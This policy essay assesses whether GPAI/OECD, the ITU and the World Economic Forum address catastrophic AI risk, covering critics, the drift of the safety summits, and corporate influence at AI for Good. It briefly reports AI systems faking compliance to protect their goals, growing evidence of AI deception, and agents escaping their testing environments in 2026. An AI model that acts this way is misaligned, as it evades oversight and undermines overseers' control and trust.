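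Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI could complete. Most of the experts' expectations fell within the two middle scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The paper assigns no probabilities and concludes that the evidence is too weak to rule out any scenario, including a variant in which superintelligent AI exceeds the most capable humans at most or all tasks. It uses information up to October 2025, and AI has improved since then, so a halt at that year's level is now less plausible than the paper suggests.

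OECD staff have told governments that they cannot rule out superintelligence by 2030, which makes it harder to treat loss of control as science fiction. But the paper is mainly about what AI will be able to do. Its description of superintelligence covers how such systems could arise but not what they might do to people. The conclusion advises policymakers to consider every scenario so that they can "capture the benefits" and "manage the potential impacts", but it doesn't recommend a particular safeguard.

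Nine government delegations contributed to the paper, including those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, but it is not an official statement by the OECD or by GPAI's members. The OECD says the paper informed the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026. That is a useful contribution to the study of catastrophic risk, even though GPAI's ministers did not mention the subject in their summary.

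### The four tests

| Test | GPAI and the OECD | ITU | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it deny the risk? | No, but the ministers' summary is silent | No | No; it calls loss of control "the ultimate threat" |
| Does it rank the risk low? | Unclear; ministers ranked nothing, but it is absent from their key projects | Yes in the 2025 keynote; unclear in 2026 | Unclear; the survey has no separate entry for AI catastrophe |
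| Does it leave the risk out of its work? | Ministers' key projects mostly do; the OECD's experts do not | Mostly, apart from standards on AI agents | No, but its remedies largely do |
| Does it name the risk without acting? | Partly; experts study it and recommend policies, but ministers have not taken up the subject | Largely; it recommends safety cases but has no project on them | Largely; it warns of loss of control but offers few measures against it |

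Nine texts are a very small sample of what these organisations publish, and they are of different kinds. A keynote has to suit its audience, while OECD staff can publish a working paper that no minister has endorsed. GPAI would look indifferent to catastrophic risk if the sample contained only the ministers' summary, and much more alert to it if the sample contained only the paper on AI's trajectories. The findings on denial are fairly secure for these texts, but a single project or speech outside the sample could change the results of the other three tests.

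## Why do safety critics object, and what is the reply?

Safety critics object that international bodies use their access to most of the world's governments to promote AI while the danger of a catastrophe grows. Defenders answer that governments ask for help with development, that other organisations already cover extreme risk, and that people whom AI harms today deserve attention first. Other organisations do study extreme risk, but none of them can turn their findings into shared rules, and the summits that set out to do so have largely moved on to other subjects.

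### Evanoff's warning in 2017

When the first AI for Good summit opened in Geneva, Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected it to help policymakers understand AI but feared that it would give "short shrift" to the technology's risks. In *The Inaugural AI for Good Global Summit Is a Milestone* (2017), he partly blamed the ITU's partner, the XPRIZE Foundation, whose founder promotes technology as a way to create abundance.

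Evanoff worried that automated propaganda could distort elections and that autonomous weapons could make wars more common. He also described an artificial general intelligence, possible by 2050, that might improve itself until nobody could control it. He argued that international bodies should spend their limited resources on reducing AI's risks, because national governments and companies were better placed to promote AI. He suggested restricting autonomous weapons under an existing arms treaty and formally adopting a set of AI safety principles.

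The 2050 date now looks too cautious, since the head of Google DeepMind gives even odds of human-level AI by the end of this decade. Governments have not done what Evanoff wanted on weapons. In July 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still calling for international law to ban machines that select and kill people without human control, according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*.

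Evanoff also predicted that Silicon Valley would gain influence with each summit. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI for Good [Appearance?]* counts 82 speakers on AI for Good's centre stage in 2025, including 37 from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. These figures fit his prediction, but without a matching count for 2017 they don't prove that industry's share has grown.

His complaint about "short shrift" has held up less well, at least for what people say on stage. Stuart Russell spoke about controlling AI at the second summit and said such gatherings had helped raise awareness of the problem, according to the ITU's *How the responsible use of AI will determine its impact*. Swissinfo's *'In 2023 governments woke up to the realities of AI'* reported that he later returned to Geneva for another AI for Good summit. At the 2025 summit, a panel discussed AI that pretends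 to comply in order to protect its own goals. One attendee described this to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, as a "profound existential threat". The 2026 programme covered the security of AI agents and the testing of models.

But Evanoff was right to want international bodies to work on reducing risk, which matters more than speeches. Nine years later, the ITU's own programme still has no project dedicated to loss of control.

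### Most critics have a wider target

In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests are largely dictating" how fast AI develops and in what direction. The ITU reported the remark in its own account of the UN dialogue, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Bengio was describing the technology's development rather than the ITU, and he proposed more international coordination as the remedy.

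Russell has been harsher, though his accusation was aimed at governments in general. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this "a total dereliction of duty", as Courthouse News reported. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

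The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, is on friendly terms with the Forum. The institute said in its newsletter *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026) that it was "honoured to attend" the Davos meeting that January. It criticised Dario Amodei of Anthropic for saying there that his company could not slow down, but it didn't criticise the hosts. Its president, Max Tegmark, also spoke on a Forum panel about AI ethics, where he contrasted the strict rules for drug makers with the lack of rules for AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026).

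Another general criticism comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its paper *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) concluded that international efforts were not on track to detect or prevent the development of unacceptably dangerous AI systems. The paper discussed the UN, the G7, the OECD and the safety summits, but did not single out GPAI, the ITU or the Forum for blame.

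Of these five critics, then, only Evanoff faults one of the three bodies by name, and his target was a single summit. The other four criticise companies, governments or international AI governance as a whole. It would be wrong to present Bengio or Russell as accusers of the ITU or the Forum, since both have used these bodies' platforms to warn about AI. The charge against the three bodies therefore depends on whether a general argument applies to them. Put together, the critics' argument runs roughly like this:

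1. An AI catastrophe would cross borders, so no government can protect its people alone.
2. Governments have to act before they have proof, because the proof might be the catastrophe itself.
3. GPAI, the ITU and the Forum already have the members and the public attention to begin.
4. Their agendas mostly concern the uses and benefits of AI.
5. They are therefore spending scarce attention in the wrong place.

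### Global stakes and action before proof

Cass-Beggs and colleagues focus on two dangers: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Either could kill millions or even billions. If a country forbids its own companies to release models that can help design a virus, someone could still design one with a foreign model, and travellers could bring the infection in. Even a person who thinks this unlikely can accept that one government could not prevent it alone.

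The need to act early is harder to establish. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's argument that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. In Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This argument is weak on its own, because science cannot give that guarantee for biotechnology either. Bengio's stronger point is that there is growing evidence of AI systems behaving deceptively, so watching how a technology behaves, which is the usual way of gaining confidence in it, may not work.

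Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of data on pumps, valves and operators. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a new AI model, so a government that waits for one could wait a very long time.

The speed of AI progress is the other reason to act early. The UN panel's report gives two rates for how fast the length of tasks AI agents can handle has been doubling, every seven months and every four months. If the slower rate held until the ITU's next regular conference in 2030, agents could handle tasks more than 100 times as long as they can today. At the faster rate, the tasks would be about 4,000 times as long. The trend may well not hold for four years, but a body that can change its mandate only once in that time has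 good reason to prepare in case it does.

Opponents can reply that early action has drawbacks too, especially if it rests on guesses. The strength of this reply depends on the action proposed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a treaty with four tiers of restriction. AI that poses a negligible risk to global safety would need no international rules, while riskier systems would need a licence that met common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the fourth, the most dangerous, until adequate safeguards existed. If the fears behind it proved false, the treaty could delay new medicines and cost companies a great deal of money.

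GPAI, the ITU and the Forum can take only voluntary steps, such as proposing a testing method or a company pledge. These would require only a few staff and some meetings. A danger that is too uncertain to justify a ban can easily justify steps this small. The argument for acting before there is proof therefore applies more strongly to these three bodies than to a regulator with real powers.

### What governments ask for

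The critics say these bodies have the members and attention to act. They are plainly right about the attention, given the crowds at Davos and AI for Good. The reply is that members and attention do not give these bodies authority. The ITU's resolution on AI keeps its work close to telecommunications, and GPAI's experts cannot publish an official report unless its member governments agree.

The critics' claim about agendas has good support. In its submission to the consultation before the UN's July 2026 dialogue, the OECD (2026) presents GPAI's policy toolkit for governments as a key forthcoming output. It recommends that the dialogue promote AI adoption in fields such as health, finance and education. The OECD does offer its work on incidents and company reporting, but the submission doesn't mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. The OECD also asks the UN three times to avoid duplicating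 existing work.

Leaders at Davos that year focused on returns on investment, national control over AI, open systems and changes at work, according to Stanford HAI's *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026). There was a session on human-level AI, but it was not the main topic.

Defenders can reply that an organisation of governments should work on what governments want. In the UN consultation, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This result supports the defenders, since governments run GPAI and the ITU, but it also shows that most of the other groups consulted share the critics' priority.

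The responses are weaker evidence about catastrophe. The form asked people to choose up to four themes from a list set by the UN General Assembly. The theme closest to catastrophic risk was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which could equally cover a hiring tool that doesn't discriminate. The respondents were also not a representative sample, because people and organisations chose whether to write in.

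Groups outside government also asked for very different things. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, asked for industry to take part on an equal footing with governments. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties that richer countries should carry more of the burden. Neither request is mainly about preventing a catastrophe. However, more than 500 submissions supported continuing the process after July, according to IT-Online.

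Governments of poorer countries have a serious case for putting capacity first, because a health minister whose clinics lose their internet connection every afternoon will get little from a standard for testing frontier models. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the dialogue, told Kawamori that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they may never catch up. Guterres told the dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison.

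Building capacity can also support safety, though. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, told the dialogue that one of the least-discussed divides was the lack of "oversight capacity". A country that trains ten people to evaluate models can check a developer's claims, and its diplomats can negotiate about loss of control without relying on American or Chinese experts. A school robotics club may benefit pupils, but it doesn't build this kind of capacity. Safety critics would do better to ask what kind of capacity these bodies are building than to object to capacity-building in general.

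*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research report by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues from the Geneva Graduate Institute, supports this approach. The experts they surveyed and interviewed considered catastrophic risk urgent and ranked military use of AI as the most severe danger. The students found that near-term cooperation was most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary for risks, because none of these requires governments to reveal sensitive information. GPAI already works on all three to some extent.

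Safety was on the agenda of the UN dialogue but featured little in its results. It was one of the four themes, and Guterres made it the first of his priorities, calling for "common baselines for frontier systems". Afterwards, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs listed four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list did not include common baselines for frontier systems. Because the co-chairs were recording agreement, the omission probably means that governments disagreed about frontier safety or had little to say about it, even though their delegations had heard the warnings.

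The defence that members want development does not work for the Forum, which has no member governments and chooses its own subjects.

### Who already covers extreme risk

Defenders also reply that separate bodies exist for extreme risk, so GPAI, the ITU and the Forum can reasonably work on something else. If this were true, it would answer the charge almost completely.

| | What it does | What it leaves to others |
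|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews the science on the risks of advanced AI, with contributions from 33 countries to the 2025 edition | Deciding what governments should do |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions assess AI's opportunities and risks each year | Policy recommendations, which its co-chairs declined to make |
| National AI safety institutes | Study and test advanced models | Rules that apply across borders |

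*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. These bodies are much better suited than the ITU to testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon, because they can hire specialists, keep dangerous results secret and arrange access to models before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American body has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models.

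Several researchers prefer many specialised bodies to one central one. Writers for Brookings, an American think tank, call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature" because no single body could handle such complex problems. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that each UN agency should deal with AI within its existing field, because a general AI agency would have too many competing priorities. On this view, the ITU is right to stay close to telecommunications.

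Some safety critics partly agree with this. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies extreme risks from AI, described Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as a complement to GPAI, the OECD and the UN, which were working on a wider set of social questions. He wanted extreme risk to have its own process because he thought mixing it with inclusion, economic growth and present harms would produce weak results on all of them. If he is right, a GPAI working group on loss of control could do harm by giving governments an excuse not to create something better.

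The critics' conclusion also depends on attention being scarce. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think governments can pursue several goals for AI at once. That is true of the United States or France, which can send different officials to different meetings, but less true of a small country where one official covers AI, broadband and cybersecurity and has to choose between a workshop on farming and one on frontier models. It is also less true of GPAI's ministers, who could fit only six key future projects into the summary of their February 2026 meeting.

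### The case for putting present harms first

Some researchers reject the critics' starting point. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes the most careful case. Müller and Spielkamp say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention superintelligence receives.

They argue that many people who write about superintelligence assume it is coming, so the debate turns to how to make it safe, and citizens lose the chance to ask whether anyone should build it. This is a fair criticism of companies that present their own plans as inevitable, but it is less fair to the Future of Life Institute, which wants companies to slow down because it thinks people can still choose.

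Müller and Spielkamp also distrust arithmetic that multiplies even a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, because the result outweighs every present concern, including human rights. But safety critics can make their case without counting future people. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that AI helps cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people now alive. That amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which is enough to justify one or two projects.

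But the one in 1,000 is only a guess. If the true chance were one in ten million, the same calculation would give ten expected deaths, and a government would save more lives by fitting smoke alarms. Müller and Spielkamp point out that such estimates come from polling experts about events without precedent, not from observed frequencies. This is their best argument. It is a reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise figure, and equally anyone who is confident that the risk is close to zero.

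Müller and Spielkamp also argue that violations of rights can weaken democracies, that weak democracies find it harder to cooperate, and that governments that cannot cooperate will fail to deal with any great danger, including one from AI. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one caused by an AI system with the wrong goals, and that it gets far less attention because it is harder to model. They suspect bias in which risks get attention, but acknowledge that this needs more research. If they are right, protecting courts and elections from misuse of AI would also reduce catastrophic risk.

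They suspect, finally, that AI companies like to talk about extinction because it doesn't hurt their business. A company that funds research on superintelligence looks responsible and can keep selling products that manipulate users or strain local water supplies. Later, in mid-2026, Anthropic called for the option to slow or pause the development of frontier AI, and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body that could slow it, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *What does global governance of AI look like?*. This complicates the argument, because a real slowdown would cost both companies a lot of money, although asking for the option of one costs much less.

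Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, goes further than AlgorithmWatch. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She argues that because AI is a product people design, its makers should be legally liable and its operators should answer for how they use it. She is more afraid of governments that stop valuing human lives and of companies that grow too powerful to regulate. According to RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng took a similar view on a panel at Davos, describing AI as a tool and dismissing fears that it would escape control.

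The view of AI as a product like any other has become harder to defend. In October 2026, the OECD's incident monitor recorded that agents from several leading companies had escaped their testing environments. The escapes show that a tool can act in ways its operators did not intend or permit, though they were not catastrophes and don't prove that one is coming. Bryson's remedies would still help, because a developer that had to pay for the damage an escaped agent caused would have a strong reason to test it more carefully, whether or not anyone in the company believed in existential risk.

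The argument that present harms should come first, even if correct, is only a partial defence of the three bodies. It would justify a GPAI that spent most of its time on discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers, but it does little to justify an agenda of adoption, investment and competitiveness. In RSIS's *Governing AI Beyond the Hype* (2026), José Miguelito Enriquez is as critical of industry optimism as he is of talk of doom, and he wants governments to confront job losses and data centres' energy use. People who hold this view would probably find much of the Forum's recent AI work as unsatisfactory as the safety critics do.

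### When the safety summits changed course

Safety critics answer the division-of-labour defence by pointing to what happened to the bodies meant to handle extreme risk. The 2023 Bletchley summit began a series of meetings for this purpose. They were supposed to build agreement on the science, make companies present their safety plans, and prepare governments to cooperate on cross-border dangers.

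France hosted the series in Paris in February 2025, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and economic opportunity. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had expected the organisers to respect the original purpose, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room, and researchers used hotels around the city to present work on security threats. An opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

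The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The *Times* reported that the United States had insisted that the final statement not refer to existential risk. The United States then refused to sign it anyway. Britain also refused, partly because the statement did not say enough about national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that discussion of present harms was muted in Paris as well, so the summit had not simply shifted its attention from existential risk to present harms.

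The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not restore the original focus. Its declaration emphasised access to AI, skills, social empowerment and environmental sustainability. According to RSIS, 90 countries endorsed it, compared with about 60 for the Paris statement. Governments that want many signatures may leave out subjects such as extreme risk.

The summits have drifted, but not all the specialist bodies have. The researchers who were supposed to inform the summits are still producing evidence. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) describes a panel in New Delhi on the latest International AI Safety Report, where Bengio warned about agents that operate for long periods with little human oversight. The head of Britain's AI Security Institute and a Singaporean minister joined him on the panel.

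The UN panel's co-chairs believe that recommending policies would politicise their evidence. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the recommendations to someone else. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online guide to international initiatives, finds none that covers emergency response to an AI disaster or checks whether countries comply with an agreement. Even national testing bodies can have limited authority. Tanner and colleagues note that the American order on early access to frontier models gives only a consultative role to the agency that houses the country's AI testing centre.

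The failure in Paris doesn't show that GPAI, the ITU or the Forum would do better. France and the United States, which did much to remove risk from that summit, are both members of GPAI, and any strong statement there would need their consent. Moving the subject to a different meeting would not change their minds. A technical task that needs less political agreement, such as a common method for reporting escaped agents, would have better prospects.

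The UN dialogue could give governments another chance to act on the evidence. When it reconvenes in May 2027, it will have the scientific panel's next annual report to consider, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel has a three-year term, but participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

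## Do companies set the agenda?

Companies have a lot of influence over the ITU's AI for Good programme and over the Forum, which depends on their fees. There is much less evidence that this influence is why these bodies neglect catastrophic risk. A company can shape a body by funding it, sitting on it or affecting who speaks there, and all three have happened recently at AI for Good.

### Paying for the summit

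The AI for Good summit has sponsors, but how much they pay does not appear to be public. If five companies covered most of the cost, the organisers would have good reason to avoid offending any of them, whereas if sponsors covered only a small part, the summit could easily go ahead without one of them.

It is easier to see what companies get from the summit than whether they set the agenda. According to the ITU, the 2026 summit had 20,000 square metres of exhibition space for more than 200 demonstrations by start-ups, universities, UN agencies and large technology companies. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, complained in an interview with Goudarzi (2025), *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organisers took pride in attendance and sponsorship when they should have measured whether people's lives improved.

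Companies also support particular projects. The ITU trains students and teachers in robotics with Google and the musician will.i.am, who runs an AI company. He and a senior Google executive sit on AI for Good's new commission. These ties give ITU staff a practical reason to stay on good terms with Google, though they don't show that Google bought its seat, since it would be an obvious candidate anyway.

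### Sitting on the Commission

In July 2026 the ITU gave companies a more formal role by launching the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, are the co-chairs. Doreen Bogdan-Martin is the permanent vice-chair, and the ITU provides the secretariat, according to the commission's *Strategic Overview*. IT Edge News published a list of 44 founding members.

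| Where the members come from | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment funds | 27 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| National governments | 8 | The presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland |
| International organisations | 6 | ITU, UNESCO, World Trade Organization |
| Non-profit groups | 2 | The B Team, Human Technology Foundation |
| Industry associations | 1 | GSMA, which represents mobile networks |

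Business therefore has about 60% of the seats, and nobody on the list represents a university. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, described the Commission as "full of Big Tech executives" when only some of the names were known. The full list is more mixed, with the heads of a cheese maker, a steel company, a staffing agency and five companies that own mobile networks. OpenAI and Meta are not on it.

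This mix matters for catastrophic risk because most of the 27 businesses buy AI or sell the connections it runs on. The network owners would gain customers from almost any plan to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline. The governments of Rwanda and Namibia also want those people online, for different reasons. Nearly everyone on the Commission already wants a programme about access, so nobody there needs to push hard for one.

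The membership also overlaps with the Forum's. André Hoffmann of Roche, Julie Sweet of Accenture and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of the World Trade Organization are all trustees of the Forum. When two bodies seem to reach the same view of AI independently, shared members may be part of the reason.

The Commission cannot make rules. It meets once a year, at the summit, and issues "calls to action" together with specific initiatives. Its work falls under three themes:

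- **Trust** covers "responsible AI" and how much intervention its development needs.
- **Access** covers infrastructure and skills, especially in developing countries.
- **Impact** covers the use of AI on global problems, with commitments from governments and companies.

Under the first theme, commissioners will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" while allowing for innovation. This means a group in which companies hold most of the seats will discuss how much to regulate AI, and whether governments or the companies themselves should do it. The theme's stated aim is to promote public trust, which an advertising campaign could raise without making AI any safer.

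Safety is among the Commission's tasks, though not prominently. Benioff told Axios that the first meeting would cover infrastructure, health, education, food security and disaster response, as well as "ensuring trust and safety" (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026). The Commission's own overview does not use the word "safety". According to the overview, the Commission plans to consider how societies should respond to "unintended consequences or negative outcomes", the concentration of computing power and data, and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgement. "Unintended consequences" could include an escaped AI agent, but also much smaller harms, such as chatbots making pupils lazy.

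The commissioners first met on 8 July. They called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical uses of AI, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the Commission described its priority as reaching people who are offline. Neither account mentions any decision about catastrophic risk.

Outside the Commission, the ITU took a more relevant step that week by announcing a focus group on AI agents. The group will work on digital identity and on ways to keep agents' behaviour accountable throughout their use. Companies will have plenty of influence there too, since their engineers help write ITU standards, but the group at least has a technical problem to solve.

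The Commission has 44 busy members and meets once a year, so ITU staff will probably do much of its detailed work. Suppose they prepare two proposals about trust: a checklist for hospitals buying AI, and a public register of agents that escape their developers' control. Every company on the Commission might like the checklist, but the register might embarrass three of them. A sensible official could drop the register before anybody objected. Such influence is hard to prove or rule out because it leaves little evidence.

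### The open letter

In the week of the Commission's first meeting, more than 45 organisations and experts objected to its membership. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the signatories, announced the protest in *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). Other signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and digital rights groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

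In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, the signatories welcomed the Commission's ambition and thanked the ITU for helping to include civil society in the UN's Global Dialogue. They asked for independent civil society and academic members on the Commission, a regular way for such groups to inform its work, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN dialogue and scientific panel. They also offered to meet Bogdan-Martin that week.

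Their complaint is largely right. Two of the 44 members come from non-profit groups, but one of those groups, The B Team, is an organisation of business leaders. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued in an interview for *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from those whom AI harms. Chief executives usually learn of such harm much later, through lawsuits or newspapers.

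The clearest change since then is on the AI for Good Global Commission's website. An earlier version of its *About Us* page listed civil society among the groups the Commission brings together. The later version mentions only government, business and international institutions, which describes the membership more accurately, and adds that "New Commissioners are set to join". The Commission promises a wider range of views but does not specify whether any of the new members will come from the groups that complained. The new wording may not be a response to the letter.

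According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), civil society groups were among the 180 people at a separate meeting on AI governance at the UN's Geneva headquarters on the day the Commission first met. They discussed human rights checks in product design, but also red lines for AI and a report on safety risks in poorer countries. So some of the people missing from the Commission were willing to discuss limits on AI.

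The letter is about rights, democracy, labour, the environment and who gets to take part. It mentions international security in passing but does not refer to loss of control or mass death, and no organisation devoted to catastrophic risk signed it. If the ITU met all the signatories' requests, the Commission would be more representative but might still do nothing about catastrophic risk.

### Birhane's keynote

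Organisers who choose the speakers can also restrict what they say. The ITU invited Birhane to give a keynote at the AI for Good summit on 8 July 2025. By her account, she sent a summary more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. Two hours before the talk, organisers told her to change it substantially, turn it into an informal interview without slides, or withdraw.

Over the next hour they went through the slides. According to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also told Goudarzi that she removed a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data.

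Birhane refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Cisco and the data company Palantir. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that these five would not stand out. They then told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide in it. The online video is missing the first five or six minutes, and she said the organisers gave no reason.

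The ITU told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. It did not deny demanding the cuts. Jefford (2025) noted in *Daily Brief* that Geneva's local press also covered the dispute. Birhane later gave the full talk at the Mozilla Foundation's MozFest, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

Most of the details come from Birhane alone, but her account of the cuts is probably accurate. She has published both versions of her slides, and the ITU had good reason to correct her if she was wrong.

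It is less clear why the organisers wanted the cuts. Those about Gaza and Israel could easily reflect a UN agency's fear of offending governments. Those about Meta and the five logos point more towards concern about companies, and the offer to add hundreds of logos suggests that the organisers minded singling out particular firms more than the message about war crimes. They may also have worried about a lawsuit. There is no evidence that any company asked for a change or even knew about the slides, though the organisers could have anticipated a company's objections without being asked.

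The case is strong evidence that critics of companies face obstacles at AI for Good, but it is not evidence that organisers suppress warnings of catastrophe. The ITU had announced Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as speakers at the same summit, and both are famous for warning that AI might escape human control. Their warnings are usually about the technology as a whole, so a sponsor can listen to them without being singled out.

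Birhane counted just under half of the speakers on the summit's main stage as coming from industry. Companies now hold a larger share than that of the seats on the Commission. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now thought little had changed by 2026. He told Stokel-Walker that the summit had "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means", and Access Now planned a rival event called "Not AI for Good".

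### What 100 news articles can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, meaning that they gain enough influence over the rules to make them serve the industry at the public's expense. The mechanisms include lobbying, private meetings, sponsoring events, hiring former officials and playing down risks.

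The researchers tested the list on 100 news articles. Two of the researchers read each article separately, marked any mechanisms they recognised and copied out the supporting passages. They then discussed their disagreements and kept only the labels they agreed on. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none.

That result sounds worse than it is, because it depends heavily on the choice of articles. A quarter of them came from a collection that the researchers had built around regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports about AI regulation, a subject that naturally involves companies arguing with governments. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second.

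The labels also require a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. In one case, the French AI company Mistral formed a partnership with a German defence start-up, reportedly to build closer ties with the German government. One reader called this economic coercion of a government and the other did not. The team then narrowed the definition to explicit threats and dropped the label in this case.

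A study like this can give investigators a useful checklist of the tactics companies use. It cannot show how common capture is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, or whether a tactic changed a government's decision. The 3% figure almost certainly understates lobbying, because reporters are rarely present when it happens. The Reuters articles date from around the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the safety summits in Britain, South Korea and France, none of which GPAI, the ITU or the Forum ran. The study therefore gives a reason to look for capture at these bodies, but it doesn't find any there.

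The keynote and the study are not independent pieces of evidence, because Birhane was involved in both. She led the study after her dispute with the ITU, and two of the study's other researchers had helped with her published account of the keynote. In Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, she called the findings "an urgent call to action". Researchers often care about what they study, though, and this team described its method and disagreements openly.

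Large technology companies are major sponsors of the academic conference that published the study, yet it published a paper accusing them of capturing governments. This complicates the argument about money, because it shows that sponsors do not always get the programme they would like.

### The case for having companies in the room

Companies own most of the technology, data and money that a plan for AI would need. Kagame made this argument at the Commission's launch, saying neither the public nor the private sector could deliver alone, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Benioff said only a dialogue among many kinds of participants would show how to move forward.

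This argument is particularly strong for the ITU, because it cannot compel anyone. If the Commission recommended that developers report every agent that escapes from a test, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft might well comply if they had helped to design the scheme. A commission of professors and human rights lawyers could write a stricter scheme that no developer adopted. The ITU also depends on others for large sums of money. Its Partner2Connect coalition, which gathers commitments to expand internet access, has passed its target of $100 billion, several hundred times what member states pay the ITU in a year.

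Kagame also points to the Broadband Commission, a similar body that the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 and that he has co-chaired for 16 years. He credits it with delivering better connections on every continent. Stokel-Walker is less generous, noting that a quarter of the world's population is still offline. Neither point shows how much difference the commission made, because mobile networks would have spread to some extent without it. It is also a slightly odd model for preventing a catastrophe, because a company gains customers by connecting a village but loses them by delaying a dangerous model.

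The need for companies' help doesn't justify giving them most of the seats. A drug regulator needs data from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer doesn't vote on approval. The ITU could consult executives about what is practical and let a group with more independent members set priorities. Kagame's argument is also no reason to leave out universities, which could check what the companies claim.

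### Does talk of extinction serve companies?

Some accountability critics go further and argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies. They say a warning that a model might end the world advertises how powerful the model is and, as Müller and Spielkamp suspect, makes the company look responsible. They also say that officials who spend time on superintelligence have less time for problems such as welfare systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud.

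AI safety priorities may also suit the companies that help to set them. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked risks of AI, and that current safety priorities draw on company-led initiatives and technical research. Both harms come from customers using a product as its maker intends, so companies have a reason to prefer studying other risks.

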